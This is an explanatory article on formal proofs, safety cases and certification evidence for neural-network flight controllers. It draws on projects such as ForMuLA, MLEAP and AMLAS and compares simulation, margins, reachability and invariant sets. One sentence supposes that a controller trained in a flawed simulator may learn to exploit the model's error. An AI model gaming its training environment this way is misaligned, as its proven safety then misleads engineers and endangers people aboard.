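Solving step 4 in exact fractions would be orders of magnitude slower, so the method tolerates rounding. Suppose the solver has to show that the interval from −2 to 2 lies inside the interval from −3 to 3. This is true because 3 × 2/3 = 2 and 2/3 is at most 1. The solver returns 0.6667, and 3 × 0.6667 is 2.0001, an error of 0.0001. The checking rule accepts an error of ε if the multiplier is at most 1 − ε/3, which here is about 0.99997. Since 0.6667 is well below that, the rounded result still proves that the first interval lies exactly inside the second. The rule fails only if the inner set nearly touches the edge of the outer one.

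The two small demonstrations, a mass pushed by a force and a jet engine model, each have two state variables and no neural network. For the mass, Hellwig and colleagues checked by eye on a plot that one set lay inside the other, and noted that their theorem could supply the formal proof.

The prover's model also omits the disturbances, so the machine-checked part of the argument covers only undisturbed motion. The model's error bound for the mass's velocity grows by a millionth of a metre per second every second, while the disturbance included in the reachability analysis could add 0.1 metres per second in the same time. Wider error intervals could probably fix this, but it is a large omission for a flight controller. Adding a network would also require certificates for the network's bounds.

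### Does the property imply the safety requirement?

The pitch proof shows that the angle of attack stays within 2 degrees of its target. If the target is 14 degrees and the wing stalls at 15, the aircraft can stall without violating the property. To rule out a stall, someone also has to show that the target never exceeds 13 degrees.

Properties that look sensible can also miss the dangerous case. The slide presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away, as intended, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not always do so when the intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance. An applicant who had checked only the first property would have had a valid proof but missed the defect.

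The usual defence is to derive the properties from the hazards rather than from what is easy to verify. Paul and colleagues organise their argument this way, around three claims called the Overarching Properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the implementation follows the specification in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the implementation beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

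Innocuity is hard to apply to a network, because nobody can identify the parts that the specification doesn't require. Paul and colleagues instead ask for a list of everything that could go wrong, with a requirement to guard against each item, either on the network or on a later part of the system. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when its three position inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This helps if one input is wrong, but if all three have the same error, they agree and the system doesn't announce a failure.

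They admit in a footnote that it is hard to prove such a list complete. A closed-loop proof shortens the list, because it covers anything the network might do within the proof's assumptions. But the proof can't add a hazard that the analysts forgot and the model leaves out.

### ForMuLA and what followed

ForMuLA (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*) was the first joint attempt by a regulator and a manufacturer to fit such proofs into learning assurance. EASA and Collins Aerospace published its report in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, and it plays no part in flight control.

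According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help meet the agency's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, with statistical methods supporting the checks on data quality. A companion paper by Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explains that the team made the problem manageable by proving a property in a neighbourhood of each point in the test data rather than for every possible input. They combined sound bounds with a simulation-based search for counterexamples, and left for future work how well the local results represent the global property.

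Collins also gave the problem to the verification competition, where it is still in use. The three networks there have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings over a window of time. The checks are as follows:

- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40%, and the estimate must not change too much.
- **Monotonicity:** readings shift by 5 to 20% from a recorded point, and the estimate must move in the expected direction.
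- **Intended behaviour:** if the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

The widest robustness check still leaves at least 384 of the inputs fixed, which is consistent with EASA naming scaling as the main challenge. The results are evidence about the network only near recorded data. That is useful for a maintenance tool but falls well short of the global bound that a closed-loop proof needs.

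EASA passed ForMuLA's results to MLEAP, a larger research project by Airbus Protect and two French partners. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the project's May 2024 final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that no single method or tool was enough to judge whether a data set is complete and representative, and that all the methods they tried needed expert interpretation. This makes proofs more attractive for small controllers, since a proof over the whole input range doesn't depend on how complete the training data were.

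Collins has continued in the same direction with *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, in which Clavière presents a mathematical bound on a network's error on new inputs instead of the usual statistical one. Verification tools have also become better at expressing monotonicity. The competition's old problem format didn't allow comparisons between two runs of one network, but a version released in 2026 does, and the organisers added 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks.

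There is still no agreement on certification credit for set-based proofs. Cofer proposed in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify up to level A, with formal methods as one way of ruling out unintended behaviour. Authorities and the draft industry standard still stop well below level A. In a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov nevertheless expects formal methods to play a large role.

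### Where a proof fits in a safety case

A proof would be one item in a much larger file. Agogino and colleagues list the evidence they consider necessary, at a minimum, for a learned component:

- requirements that state what the component is for, its safety constraints and its operating environment
- the choice of learning algorithm, and the model's design, complexity and performance
- the required performance during development, after training and again after conversion to executable form
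- the details of that conversion
- the integration of the network into the component, and of the component into the aircraft system
- verification and validation of all of these

They also call for valid data. Formal methods appear under verification, as a way to specify and check properties. The list covers frozen networks trained on labelled examples. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given assurance level, so an applicant can't tell from it whether a proof would suffice.

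*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing safety-case method, to reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The adapted method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

The data stage changes most, because there is no fixed data set to inspect. Instead, the developers write a training plan and a test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan. If training uses a simulator, it has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the network the kind of inputs it will receive in service. The worked example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, so the method has not yet been tested against anything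 like an aviation target.

Requiring an accurate simulator is another way of assuming that the plant model is accurate. If engineers train a controller in a simulator and then prove it safe with the same equations, an error in those equations affects both the training and the proof. The controller may even have learned to exploit the error. A separately developed model for the proof would help, as would flight data that neither the training team nor the proof team had used.

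### Comparing the kinds of evidence

Flight control engineers already use gain and phase margins as a standard way to express how much error a loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's response can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much phase lag the loop can tolerate. A common requirement is a gain margin of a factor of two in either direction and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

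In the earlier split of the pitch model, the controller supplies −3α − 1.5q. The loop stays stable when that response doubles or halves. Its phase margin is 78 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of 0.56 seconds. The ellipse proof assumed no delay, so the margin adds information about tolerance to delay, but it doesn't show how far a gust can push the nose. For a neural network, engineers would have to calculate the margin separately around many flight conditions, because the network's slope changes from one region to the next.

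| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation campaign | How a detailed model behaves in the cases tried, including stall and actuator limits | The cases in between, and very rare failures |
| Linear margins | How much extra gain or delay the loop tolerates near one flight condition | Large motions, actuator limits and transitions between conditions |
| Reachability analysis | No covered start leads to an unsafe state before the deadline, whatever the allowed disturbances | Everything after the deadline, and starts outside the set |
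| Robust invariant set | The aircraft never leaves the set, for unlimited time | Starts outside the set, and changes in the aircraft that the model omits |
| Runtime assurance | The backup can keep the aircraft safe whatever the network commands | Whether the monitor, backup and sensors work, and how often they intervene |

All five usually start from the same model of the aircraft. If the model's lift curve is wrong near the stall, the simulations, the margins and the proofs can all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Flight tests are the main independent check, but they are hardest to do near the edge of the flight envelope, where the model is most likely to be wrong.
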